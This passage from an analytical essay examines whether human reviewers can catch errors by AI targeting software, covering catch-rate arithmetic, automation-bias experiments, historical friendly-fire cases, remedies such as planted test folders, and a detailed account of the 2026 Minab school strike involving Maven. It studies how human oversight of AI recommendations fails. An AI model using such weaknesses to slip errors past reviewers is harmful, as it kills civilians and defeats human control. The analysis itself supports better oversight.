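wrong strikes = proposed targets × share wrong × (1 − catch rate).

If the software proposes 1,000 targets and 10 percent of them are wrong, the reviewers have 100 mistakes to find. The force makes 20 wrong strikes if they catch 80 percent of those mistakes, and 90 if they catch 10 percent.

If the reviewers also approve all 900 real targets, the list they pass on is about 2 percent wrong in the first case. In the second, it is 9 percent wrong, only slightly better than the 10 percent before review. A commander who will accept one wrong strike in 100 needs reviewers to catch about 91 percent of the errors on this list.

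The catch rate can also mislead. An officer who rejects every tenth target without opening the folder will catch about 10 percent of the mistakes, but the share of wrong targets on the list will stay about the same because he rejects real targets at the same rate. Review makes a list more accurate only if reviewers reject wrong targets at a higher rate than real ones, so anyone who measures the catch rate should also count the real targets that reviewers reject.

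Armed forces don't usually publish either figure, so most of the evidence on the fourth premise comes from laboratory experiments, a few accidents, and the accounts of people who have done the work.

### What a reviewer needs

Even a careful officer will miss mistakes if there is nothing to check the software's proposal against. An officer who sees a photograph labelled "launcher" can notice that it shows a bus. But if the software picked out a house because of its occupants' phone calls, and the officer sees only the score, he can't find the mistake however long he looks. He needs information that the software didn't use, such as a source who knows the street or a list of registered clinics.

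A reviewer also needs time to examine a proposed target and the authority to reject it. An officer whose superiors shout for more targets, as one of Lavender's users described, may have the formal right to reject a proposal but will face consequences for using it. Rank and experience also matter. In *Neither Pandora's box nor a panacea*, Schneider expects young personnel who are new to combat to be especially unlikely to challenge a system's errors. She directs a wargaming programme at the Hoover Institution, but her article is an opinion piece and reports no experiment on reviewers.

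Finally, the reviewer needs a reason to doubt a proposal. After reading 300 correct ones, he has no particular reason to open the folder on the next.

Adding reviewers helps only if they can make different mistakes. If five people check each target and each independently catches half the errors, about 3 percent of errors (0.5⁵) get past all five. But if all five trust a map that shows a clinic as a barracks, neither they nor a sixth reviewer who trusts the same map will catch that error.

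Real cases probably fall in between. Of 100 wrong proposals, 20 might come from an out-of-date database that every reviewer relies on. If five reviewers each independently catch half of the other 80, they let through 2 or 3 of those and all 20 from the database. Ten reviewers would stop nearly all of the 80 but still none of the 20. The shared folder in the American targeting cycle can have the same effect, because many people may sign off on a wrong entry in it.

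Reviewers can also lose their independence by working with the software. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* describes three experiments in which people classified images with the help of a biased AI system. They accepted its recommendations even when these were noticeably wrong, and in one experiment they kept making its errors after the researchers took the system away. An analyst who has spent a year approving a program's proposals may have learned to identify militants by the same criteria, and would then be a poor check on it.

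### Twenty seconds for each person

One officer reported spending 20 seconds on each review. At that rate, reviewing all 37,000 people on Lavender's longest list would take about 206 hours, and ten officers could finish in under three working days. Even at ten minutes each, the reviews would take over 6,000 hours. At an hour each, they would take 37,000 hours, or about 18 years of full-time work for one person.

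What the officer checked matters even more. Confirming that the target is a man can catch a woman whom the software marked by mistake, but it would not catch any male civilians, even if the officer had spent an hour on it.

*What is Human in Judgment?* considers it likely that early reports of reviewers making decisions within seconds were incorrect. Citing later Washington Post reporting, the paper attributes the use of Lavender to the confidence levels commanders had chosen to accept. If so, the reviewers were carrying out a policy that tolerated some errors, and more time would not have changed the result much.

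American figures also suggest that fewer people now handle each target. According to the same paper, a unit of 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell that needed more than 2,000 support staff during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Most of those staff were presumably not there to question targets, but some must have read the original reports and could have noticed that something was wrong.

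### Why people miss rare mistakes

A reviewer's task resembles that of an airport screener, who looks at hundreds of harmless bags for each one that contains a weapon. Psychologists have studied such searches for two decades and find that people get worse at them as the thing they are looking for becomes rarer. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, called such performance "disturbingly inaccurate". *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that people in an artificial baggage-screening task were four times as likely to miss a target when 1 percent of bags contained one as when 50 percent did.

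Even trained people miss more targets when targets are rare. In an experiment by Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Jeremy Wolfe, expert readers of breast X-rays missed 30 percent of cancers when these were as rare as in ordinary screening, but only 12 percent of the same cancers when they were common, according to *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*. The difference was larger in a baggage-screening game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Players found 92 percent of the illegal items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time.

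Researchers still disagree about why people miss rare targets. People may give up sooner when they expect to find nothing, or press the "nothing here" button out of habit. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10 or 50 percent of trials. Their paper, *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attributes most of the misses to drifting attention.

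An officer who reviews the output of targeting software has to find the wrong proposals, which are rare. Better software makes them rarer, so it can also make him worse at finding them. The numbers in the table are invented.

| Situation | Targets proposed | Share wrong | Wrong proposals that reviewers miss | Wrong strikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original software | 1,000 | 10% | 20% | 20 |
| Better software, reviewers equally alert | 1,000 | 1% | 20% | 2 |
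| Better software, reviewers less alert | 1,000 | 1% | 60% | 6 |
| The same, with five times as many targets | 5,000 | 1% | 60% | 30 |

In the third row the software makes a tenth as many mistakes, but the reviewers miss three times as large a share of them. Wrong strikes still fall from 20 to 6, which is a worthwhile improvement but much smaller than the engineers would have predicted. Wrong strikes rise above the original number only in the last row, where the force uses the better software to attack more targets. A defender could point out that these 30 wrong strikes come with 4,950 correct ones, a lower error rate than the original list had after review.

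The comparison with baggage screening is imperfect, because a screener searches a picture for a shape, whereas an officer reading a target folder has to judge whether several pieces of evidence support a conclusion. The officer may get bored more slowly, or may find mistakes harder to see. But research on automation suggests a similar problem. *What is Human in Judgment?* cites a 2016 review, which found that people relied wrongly on automation more often when it was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. The researchers who wrote to Google in 2018 had a similar fear about commanders.

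Katrina Manson told GZERO Media about a US Army artillery targeter who distrusted the system at first but came to trust it. He ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept" as potential targets appeared on his screen, with little information about why the software had flagged them. Manson says the work leading up to a commander's decision now moves so fast that people are losing the ability to verify it.

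This is one man's experience of an early step in targeting, as relayed by a reporter. He may have been right to accept nearly everything he saw. But his clicks would have looked the same whether the proposals were right or wrong, so a later reviewer who took his acceptance as evidence would be counting the software's output twice.

### When the machine disagrees

A human reviewer may miss a mistake through inattention, or may notice a possible mistake but defer to the machine anyway. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) studied the second problem in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. They put participants in a simulated drone campaign and reminded them that errors could kill children. In each of 12 rounds, a participant saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, four with an enemy symbol and four with a civilian symbol. One image then reappeared without its symbol,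 and the participant said which symbol it had carried and how confident they were. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random, after which the participant answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

In the first experiment, with 135 people in a laboratory, participants changed their identification in 58 percent of the cases in which the robot disagreed, and reversed their decision about whether to kill in 62 percent. Their accuracy fell from 72 percent on their first answers to 54 percent after the robot disagreed. In a second experiment, with 423 people online, participants changed 67 percent of their identifications when the robot disagreed, and their accuracy fell from 65 to 41 percent.

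The robot had told all the participants that it could make mistakes. Its appearance made little difference, since people deferred 65 percent of the time even to a plain machine that displayed its answer as text. They deferred less often when they had been confident in their first answer or when that answer was "civilian", which suggests that they took the imaginary deaths seriously.

The experiment is relevant to targeting because it shows what can happen when reviewers have nothing to check a machine's advice against. The symbols had already disappeared, and nobody told the participants who had been right, so they couldn't discover that the advice was random. On average, they were only about 55 percent confident in their first answers. Under those conditions, it was reasonable to defer to a machine they believed was better at the task. Holbrook and colleagues say the task doesn't resemble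 real military procedures, and they recommend tests with soldiers and police.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, used a more military task and a much larger sample of 9,000 adults from the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or enemy by the shape of its wings and tail. They then received a suggestion, randomly right or wrong, from a supposed algorithm or human analyst, and could change their answer.

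People with the least background in AI had a 20 percent chance of changing their answers after advice from the algorithm. The chance rose to 25 percent for people with a moderate background and fell to 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a form of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. People who got every practice round right also switched less often than those who got every one wrong. Switching was not always a mistake, because some of the advice was correct.

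The later West Point study tested 236 US Military Academy cadets on the same task in May 2025 and compared them with 702 members of the earlier public sample who were of similar age and education. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft against a guide, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the algorithm's advice in 3.9 percent of trials, compared with 9 percent for the public. Counting only the rounds in which the advice was wrong, the figures were about 8 and 18 percent after adjusting for other differences.

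This is the best evidence against the fourth premise. It suggests that trained people with something to check can reject most bad advice, even within ten seconds. But a cadet who had already made the same mistake as the algorithm had no reason to switch, and that error also went through, so the 8 percent doesn't imply a catch rate of 92 percent. The cadets were also volunteers who weren't tired or under fire, and they were 77 percent accurate in practice, while the public was hardly better than chance.

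The evidence available to participants probably explains much of the difference between the two sets of results. Holbrook's participants had only their memory of a briefly shown image, and they usually deferred to the machine. The cadets, who could compare the wings and tail with a guide, seldom deferred. Nobody has run both tasks on the same people, so other explanations are possible, but an officer who reviews only a score is in much the same position as Holbrook's participants.

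The cadets also switched almost twice as often when the researchers described the adviser, human or machine, as extensively tested (8.5 percent of the time, against 4.6 percent). That is sensible if the description is true. But if a force has tested its software only under last year's battlefield conditions, the same habit would lead good officers to trust it too much.

People seem warier of an AI's moral advice than of its help with identification. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advisers in military ethical decisions, quotes participants who refused to trust "the morals of a computer", and none of them mentioned following its advice blindly. Their caution would not protect a farmer whom the software has labelled a fighter, because the moral question of whether the force may kill him hardly comes up if the reviewer accepts the label.

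### Patriot, Aegis and Petrov

Armies used automated identification long before they had machine learning. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to failures in the system that tracks aircraft and tells friend from enemy. They describe a cascade of human and mechanical errors that began with a wrong output from an automated aid and continued because the organisation's established practice was to rely on the automatic settings. The crews had formal control, but that practice gave them little reason to doubt the system's output.

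People had made the opposite mistake fifteen years earlier, in 1988, when the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. *What is Human in Judgment?* says that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but that the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it with their own wrong judgment. The review formula counts only the machine's mistakes that people fail to stop, so it leaves out wrong strikes that people cause by overruling the machine when it is right.

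Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, is the usual example of a reviewer who caught an automated error. In September 1983 he was on duty when a new satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. He judged the warning to be false and reported a malfunction. He later explained that he thought a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, that ground radar did not confirm the launch, and that he didn't fully trust the new system.

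Petrov had nearly everything a reviewer needs except time. The radar gave him independent information, his knowledge of nuclear strategy gave him a reason to doubt the alarm, and his superiors relied on his report, but he had only minutes to decide. An officer who has to approve one of several hundred targets that day may have no second sensor, and an ordinary house on a target list is less obviously implausible than a nuclear war that begins with five missiles. We can also learn very little from Petrov's decision about how often reviewers succeed. People remember him because he was right about an alarm that could have ended in catastrophe, and we can't calculate a catch rate from a single success or from the Patriot accidents.

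### How to improve the catch rate

Having reviewers judge the evidence before they see the machine's recommendation is an obvious first step, but it doesn't help much if they can't recheck the evidence afterwards. Holbrook and colleagues suggest a compulsory period of deliberation, or advice that appears only on request, citing an experiment on planning healthy meals in which such measures reduced overtrust. But their own participants already answered before the robot spoke, and most changed their answers when it disagreed. The evidence has to stay on the screen, and some of it has to come from a source other than the software.

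*What is Human in Judgment?* cites a research review which found that designs work best when they push people to verify an output independently. Explaining the software's reasoning is less reliable, because explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

Another proposal is to assign one reviewer to refute each target by looking for the best case that the building is a school or that the man is a cousin of the militant. This role gives the reviewer a reason to doubt, and a commander can protect him by making rejections part of his duties. Direct evidence is scarce, but there is a clue in research on visual search. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which researchers asked people which item looked most like a target,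 rather than whether a target was present, and people stopped missing the rare targets. The misses came back when another team then asked people to decide whether the item they had picked was a target.

Airports can't use the first question alone, because it produces a suspicious item in every bag, but a targeting staff perhaps could. If it asked a refuter for the 20 most doubtful folders out of every 200 and sent all 20 back for new intelligence, nobody would have to make the second judgment on the old evidence. The force would lose some time on real targets, and a few would escape. The laboratory result may not hold for target folders, and this would be a way to test it with small losses.

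A limit on the number of targets can be calculated from the time each review takes. If a proper check takes two hours, an officer working eight hours can review four targets a day. Reviewing the 340 a day that US forces reported striking in Iran would then require 85 officers doing nothing else, and a force with 20 could review only 80. According to the ICRC's blog, speed and scale make automation bias worse and reduce the human contribution to pressing a button, but the blog supports this with reasoning, not measurements. A limit is also riskier when the targets are launchers that will fire tomorrow, so it suits planned strikes on buildings much better than the defence of a ship.

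Giving reviewers more time may not be enough to help them catch more errors. Becker and colleagues list several failed attempts to make people search more thoroughly for rare targets. Forcing people to wait before answering didn't remove the problem, and neither did showing them which parts of the picture they hadn't looked at. Using two searchers gave mixed results.

Planting known errors among the real cases has the most experimental support. Many countries already require something similar at airports, where software adds a fake gun or bomb to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag and immediately notifies the screener that it was a test. Becker and colleagues tried the idea on 102 students who searched for a letter T among Ls, with a T present in only 10 percent of the ordinary trials. When the researchers mixed in 50 extra trials that all contained a T, and showed the students the answer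 after each, the students found more of the Ts in the ordinary trials, with no significant increase in false alarms. In a later experiment with two kinds of target and more crowded displays, the share of targets found rose from 68 to about 76 percent.

The improvement was modest and didn't extend to other kinds of target. When students had to look for both Ts and Os, and all the planted targets were Ts, they got no better at finding Os. A force can plant only the kinds of mistake that someone has thought of. If it plants folders in which vans are labeled "launcher", its reviewers may become good at spotting vans and still miss a school that an old database lists as a barracks.

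Other results are less encouraging. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe's group tried seven remedies and that only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped. Those bursts also increased false alarms. In a target review, a false alarm means an officer questions a real target, which usually does less harm than approving a wrong one. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve detection beyond what a second reader achieved.

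Planting errors also lets a staff measure the share that reviewers catch, even if it doesn't make them more alert. If the staff slips 50 false folders into a month's work and the reviewers reject 40, their catch rate for that kind of error is about 80 percent, and plausibly between 67 and 89 percent. The reviewers must not be able to recognise the planted folders, and the staff must remove them before anyone can attack the places in them. The test doesn't require access to enemy territory or investigation of bombed buildings, so a force could run it before a war starts.

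## The Minab school strike of 2026: a wrong classification that passed review

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, US missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. American target records listed the building as a naval facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the most powerful force in Iran's military. Reviewers let this false entry through, so the case serves as an unplanned test of the review process. By mid-October 2026 the Pentagon had not published its inquiry into the strike, so much of the public account comes from unnamed officials.

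### The attack and the dead

The strike came on a Saturday, which is a school day in Iran. The Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* describes how the staff heard that bombs were falling on Tehran and called parents to collect their children early. Some pupils had left and others were still waiting when explosions hit at least five buildings in the compound and brought down the school. Some of the children's fathers were officers at the Guard base next door. Other children came from the town, where most people belong to the Baluch minority.

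Counts of the dead differ. Airwars, a London group that tracks conflicts, spent months checking names and identified 157 people, including 123 children, all aged 13 or younger. It puts the total between 157 and 168. Amnesty International counted 156 dead, 120 of them children, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. Turse (2026), in *Pentagon Report*, gave at least 175. Iranian state media settled on 168, but reports disagree about whether that figure includes adults. The Associated Press gives it as the total, whereas Cohen's CNN report, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, gives it as the number of children and adds 14 adults. The Airwars list fits the Associated Press's reading better, since 168 dead children would be 45 more than the group could identify.

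### A record that nobody corrected

The school building had once belonged to the base. According to Straight Arrow News, satellite images show a single compound in 2013, and a fence and a separate entrance to the school in 2016. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), an investigation by Bloomberg News, describes a commercial image from 2018 showing brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground.

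In 2019 an American intelligence analyst examining possible targets in Iran noticed the changes and wrote a remark about them. The analyst entered it in a digital tool that had no link to the official target database, and it never reached a commander, according to *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike*, an earlier Bloomberg report in the Los Angeles Times. Over the following years other people reviewed the same building several more times, but nobody updated the database.

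That database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and often relies on people to enter changes by hand. In 2020 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, described it as "unable to meet current needs". A more automated replacement called MARS is years behind schedule. The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026, after the strike, and still treats MIDB as the authoritative source. At least two of the systems analysts use to record what they see in satellite images have historically not been connected to MIDB.

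The doctrine also makes MIDB the national database for both target lists and no-strike lists. This weakens the no-strike check, because an officer who compares a proposed target with the list of protected schools is consulting the same database again. If nobody has recorded that a barracks became a school, the building stays on the target list and off the no-strike list. Wes Bryant, who worked at the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, told the Associated Press that the no-strike list was well known to be out of date, and that the center's work on updating it stopped when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office.

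Old pictures explain only part of the failure. Targeting staff reportedly used imagery last updated seven years earlier, which would date it to about 2019, when the walls and football pitch were already there. But NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* says the imagery did not show the school. The military's pictures may have been older or less clear than the commercial ones. People who had just read "naval facility" may also have mistaken the rows where children lined up for part of a parade ground.

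### A thousand targets in a few days

In 2017, when relations with North Korea deteriorated, US intelligence agencies began updating several thousand outdated target records there, using new satellite images and other intelligence. Updating the critical ones took more than a year. Before the attack on Iran, staff had to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets within days of negotiations collapsing, according to The New Indian Express, which summarises Bloomberg's reporting.

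Planners wanted to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, and the Guard's navy was a high priority. Staff entered the Minab site into Maven with other potential targets, and it was among the recommended targets for the first day. Officials told Bloomberg that Maven cut much of the work on target lists from hours to minutes.

Commanders had at least one reason to slow down, because some Iranian records in MIDB and MARS carried warnings that the intelligence was out of date. Three people told CNN that senior commanders approved strikes anyway, including the one that hit the school, and two of them said the reason was "expediency". US officials neither confirmed nor denied this. Such a warning shows only that a record is old. If hundreds of records carried one, the warnings wouldn't have helped anyone pick out the school, but they should have lowered the commanders' confidence in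 the whole list.

The New Indian Express reports that confidence in the classification remained high at every stage. Analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders could all agree that the site was a Guard facility because they had all taken this from the same record, so each check added very little to the others.

Vetting, the optional check by intelligence agencies, was the check most likely to catch the mistake. A former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg it would be "unthinkable" to skip it for the opening day of a campaign. US Central Command, which carried out the attack, reviewed its targets beforehand. But it is unclear whether it started formal vetting, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

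Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, describes another chance to catch the error. Reviewers normally look at the target again in the last day or two before a strike. They can ask for software that finds changes by comparing satellite images pixel by pixel. The software could have found the new walls, but the procedure called for it only after someone became suspicious, and a reviewer with an old picture and no recent one to compare it with had little reason to be. Military experts told Albergotti that they didn't know whether anyone had asked for the comparison at Minab.

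After a US drone strike in Kabul killed 10 civilians in 2021, the Pentagon hired about 166 people to reduce civilian harm, according to *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026). Cuts under Hegseth left fewer than 20 people in these roles, including only one of the ten at Central Command, although ProPublica reported that the command later refilled a few of the posts.

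Nobody from the team reviewed the Minab site. Officials involved in the inquiry blamed the staff cuts and a decision to keep the team out of planning and operations. Under that decision, a team of ten would probably have missed the school too. Such reviews had been routine in recent years, though never mandatory, and included mapping the civilian surroundings of a target, estimating who would be there and finding less risky ways to attack. The officials weren't sure that a review would have caught the error, but it had a better chance than most of the other checks because mapping a neighbourhood from current sources doesn't rely on the target database. Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings.

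Haste is also harder to justify for a building than for a missile launcher, which may be moved. Laurie Blank, a lawyer who served as a special counsel at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, told Bloomberg that a rush to hit pre-planned targets "just isn't the same thing" as responding to an attack with no time to plan. The planners could defend striking quickly on the grounds that surprise was very valuable and would last only a day, but that doesn't justify including every building with an old record. Leaving this building off the list until somebody had looked at a new photograph would have harmed the campaign very little.

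### The dispute over AI's part

Officials told The New York Times (2026) in March that human error was the probable cause of the strike and new technology an unlikely one. Many people had immediately suspected AI. Anthropic, whose language model Claude works with Maven, had quarrelled publicly with the Pentagon only days before the strike. The newspaper explained that Claude helps intelligence officers identify points of interest and does not directly create targets. According to Gizmodo's summary of the same reporting, the Defense Intelligence Agency had labelled the school a target and passed this label to Central Command, but investigators did not yet fully understand how this happened. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* cites an analysis that also found no decisive role for a chatbot.

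People inside the military also seem to have had trouble tracing the decision. A person familiar with the strike told The Washington Post (2026) that there was at first some confusion about why the building was on the target list. The same article says officials thought it was an arms depot, whereas later reports call it a naval facility.

Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials, blamed the thousands of people who gather intelligence and compile target lists. He adds that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because a closer look at the satellite images or a simple internet search could have revealed the school. Software could plausibly have caught the error if somebody had given it that task, but staff were already using Maven, and no published account mentions an alert from it about the building.

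Bloomberg's investigation, published in the Los Angeles Times, gives AI a larger part but doesn't report that it misclassified anything. Officials involved in the inquiry said that some Central Command staff relied too much on the AI in Maven and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. It isn't clear why they expected this. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the data or for "identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence that its software had caused the error. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for the data, and added that users of such tools often come to expect things the contract doesn't cover.

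Palantir and the officials could both be right. The company may have delivered everything it promised, while officers checked the records less carefully because they assumed the software was checking them. That would be an error of omission, which people can make even when the software works as designed.

Crootof, a law professor, thinks blaming the technology would be a mistake. She thinks bad data probably led to the strike and argues that AI makes the consequences of bad data faster and larger. But she holds the Pentagon responsible for a deeply flawed way of selecting targets and for abandoning its own methods of reducing civilian harm. She doesn't expect a human reviewer to solve the problem, and cites the Vincennes. She writes that the cruiser's Aegis system wrongly showed the Iranian airliner as a fighter and the crew deferred to it, whereas *What is Human in Judgment?* reports that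 the crew overrode a correct identification. As long as these accounts conflict, the case is weak support for either side.

Software could also have contributed by ranking targets. According to the Arms Control Association, senior officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets. If Maven ranked the Iranian sites, it may have moved the school up to the first day because the record tied it to the Guard's navy. It would then have helped select the building for attack without classifying it. The published accounts don't establish whether a program or a person recommended the building.

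### Checks added after the strike

Palantir has since built functions into Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target for anything that would disqualify it, including inconsistencies human reviewers may have overlooked. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that these functions had already caught some anomalies. The person did not say how many, or how many wrong targets the functions had missed, so outsiders can't estimate what share of errors they catch.

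How much the new checks help depends on which sources they use. A program that searched only MIDB would have found a consistent record of a naval facility. To catch the error, it would have needed the analyst's remark, a recent image or a public map. Some targeting experts told Bloomberg they hope for software that automatically compares targets with sites such as Google Maps and refers discrepancies to a person. The Pentagon announced a similar project using AI agents in June. A program that can only flag questionable targets is much less dangerous than one that proposes them. Still, officers may come to treat the absence of an objection as confirmation, as some apparently did before Minab, and the new checks would give them more reason to do so.

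### An inquiry that the Pentagon has not released

Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, ordered the inquiry in March and gave it to an Air Force general from outside the command. The general submitted a report in April, which Central Command kept under review. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that Hegseth's advisers intended to withhold it until after the elections at the earliest, although nobody had made a final decision. The Pentagon maintained that the investigation was continuing. The House Armed Services Committee's defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the committee the final report within 30 days of completing it, and the Senate's draft is also meant to force its release. After the Kabul strike, by comparison, the Pentagon took responsibility and gave details in less than a month.

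According to Cohen, the military had also not carried out a standard review of the intelligence by early July. Staff finished the first two stages of the post-strike assessment within a week. In the third stage, usually done by the Defense Intelligence Agency, analysts go through all the relevant imagery and other sources to determine what happened, but nobody ordered this stage for Minab. A US official told CNN that the inquiry was meant to replace it, and that the matter needed investigators who had no role in the strike. The official attributed the delay since April to failures that went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes. CNN's sources disagreed, saying both reviews could have gone ahead at the same time. They also said only a handful of officers could see the inquiry's interviews, although the material could have helped commanders who were still choosing targets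 in Iran.

In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, at Minab and in a second strike at Lamerd that killed 22 people, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The mission judged that the failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence", but its report is not binding. President Trump had said in July that he didn't think anybody would ever be able to say what happened, though he conceded that old intelligence or an American mistake was possible.

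### The four premises at Minab

The first premise clearly applies here, because no one could reverse the strike once the missiles had hit. The second premise, that targets are rare, is much less relevant. The school came from a list that American analysts had compiled over many years, not from a scan of every building in Iran for signs of military use, and real military sites were presumably common on that list. The rarity of targets explains why a search of 55 million phones produces mostly wrong names, but it does not explain the error at Minab.

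On the third premise, the case gives one known error and no reliable rate. Counting only this error among the more than 1,000 targets US forces struck that day gives a rate below 0.1 percent, but that leaves out any errors that went undiscovered. Outsiders are most likely to discover a mistake like a strike on a school full of children, while a strike on a wrongly listed, empty warehouse might never be noticed. MIDB supplied information on other targets too, and if, hypothetically, 2 percent of the records behind 1,000 strikes were as outdated as this one, 20 of the strikes would have hit the wrong thing. Commanders could have estimated the share of outdated records by checking a random sample against new images before the war. The reported warnings about outdated files suggest that they knew about the problem in general but not how large it was.

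The Minab strike gives the most support to the fourth premise. Human review failed there in the way one would expect when every reviewer starts from the same false record. A link between two databases, a recent photograph, or one officer with a map and permission to object might have saved the school.

People had classified the building as a Guard facility years earlier, probably correctly at the time, and failed to change the entry when it became a school. The evidence doesn't show that an AI misclassified it. If the officials are right about Maven, it sped up the work and gave some officers the impression that something was checking the records. That supports a narrower claim than the error-cost argument makes, namely that software can weaken review without classifying anything itself.

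It is also uncertain whether a staff without Maven would have done better. They would have needed longer to prepare the list, and somebody might have used the time to order a new photograph. But people had several years after the analyst's remark to correct the record, and they reviewed the building repeatedly without doing so.

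## Whether AI makes more mistakes than people do

Officials attributed the Minab strike to "human error in wartime", the Arms Control Association reports. Defenders of AI targeting base their main objection to the error-cost argument on such mistakes. They argue that people misidentify targets too, so removing software from the process wouldn't eliminate errors. They think methods of choosing targets should be judged by which one kills fewer people by mistake.

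### Mistakes people make on their own

Larry Lewis, who directed a centre on AI and autonomy at CNA, a research organisation that analyses operations for the US military, approached the question through past campaigns. In an August 2018 comment reprinted in CNA's *Larry Lewis*, he explained that civilians die in two main ways. Either a force attacks a valid target and kills people nearby, or it mistakes civilians for a valid target. Only the second is a classification error, so even a perfect classifier would not prevent the bystanders' deaths.

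In *Redefining Human Control* (2018), Lewis argued that after four years of United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, delegates were still reasoning mostly from theory, and many had come to see human control over the trigger as a cure-all. According to CNA's *Latest News*, he called that focus "too narrow" and wanted states to judge outcomes. His evidence came from conventional warfare, in which people already controlled the trigger.

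On 29 August 2021, during the evacuation of Kabul, American drone operators followed a car around the city for hours. They concluded that the driver was preparing an attack for Islamic State, and killed him and nine other people. He was an aid worker, and all ten were civilians. According to Airwars (2022), the Pentagon accepted responsibility for 12 civilian deaths in 2021, all in Afghanistan, so this strike accounts for most of that year's official total. The operators had much more time than most reviewers of target folders get. But more video of the same man gave them no second source, and once they suspected him, an ordinary errand could look like part of a plot.

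Cases like this prove that people misidentify targets, but not how often. Calculating a rate also requires the number of strikes that hit what the force meant to hit, and an agreed count of the ones that didn't. In Somalia, even the number of civilian deaths is disputed. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* puts civilian deaths since 2007 at 91 to 167, using only incidents with fair evidence or an official admission, while US forces admit to 5. Reports of militants killed range from 3,192 to 4,877. Civilians would then make up about 2 to 5 percent of the dead on Airwars' figures, and less than 0.2 percent on the military's. Neither is a rate of misidentification, because both include bystanders, and a farmer whom everyone recorded as a militant is counted as one. Anyone who claims that AI makes fewer mistakes than people has to choose a human benchmark from this wide range.

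Direct comparisons are rare. *Maven, a system that analyzes satellite data to identify targets* reports tests in which an earlier version of Maven identified objects about 60 percent of the time, against 84 percent for analysts working with the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. These percentages seem to be shares of real objects found, in which case the failures are mostly missed targets. To show whether Maven or the analysts would attack more of the wrong people, the testers would also have to report how often each marked something harmless as a target.

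### Heller's case for machines and Bo's reply

In *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller (2023), a professor of international law, divides critics of these weapons into two camps. Deontological critics hold that it is wrong in itself for a machine to kill, for instance because whoever decides to kill should have to bear some suffering and risk. Consequentialist critics expect bad results, above all that machines without understanding or compassion will break the law of war. The error-cost argument is consequentialist, so its supporters must compare the results of machine and human decisions.

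Heller expects autonomous weapons to identify targets more accurately than soldiers do. *Countering the "Humans vs. AWS" Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (Bo, 2025) summarises his case. Soldiers trust information too readily, cling to their first impression, work under pressure and act on emotions such as anger, and he argues that autonomous weapons would have none of these weaknesses. He also answers the responsibility argument by comparing machines with soldiers. A soldier who fires on a vehicle that he honestly takes for an enemy tank commits no war crime today. So Heller thinks unpunished machine errors are an objection only if the resulting gap is "larger than the ones that currently exist when states use only human soldiers".

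David Deptula of the Mitchell Institute, which studies air power, argues in *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons* that experienced operators with well-designed autonomous weapons could make the use of force more ethical. He considers attempts to ban the weapons counterproductive.

Soldiers have weaknesses, but that doesn't mean software does better. Although a program can't panic, the Air Force's experimental missile detector was wrong three times in four while reporting 90 percent confidence.

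Marta Bo, a researcher in international law at the Asser Institute in The Hague, doubts that AI is more accurate than people, because test results may not hold in the new circumstances that war constantly produces. Many states admit that it is still difficult to train a system to recognise people who are wounded, surrendering or no longer taking part in the fighting. Bo also asks how anyone can compare machine and human targeting errors when statistics on the human ones are lacking.

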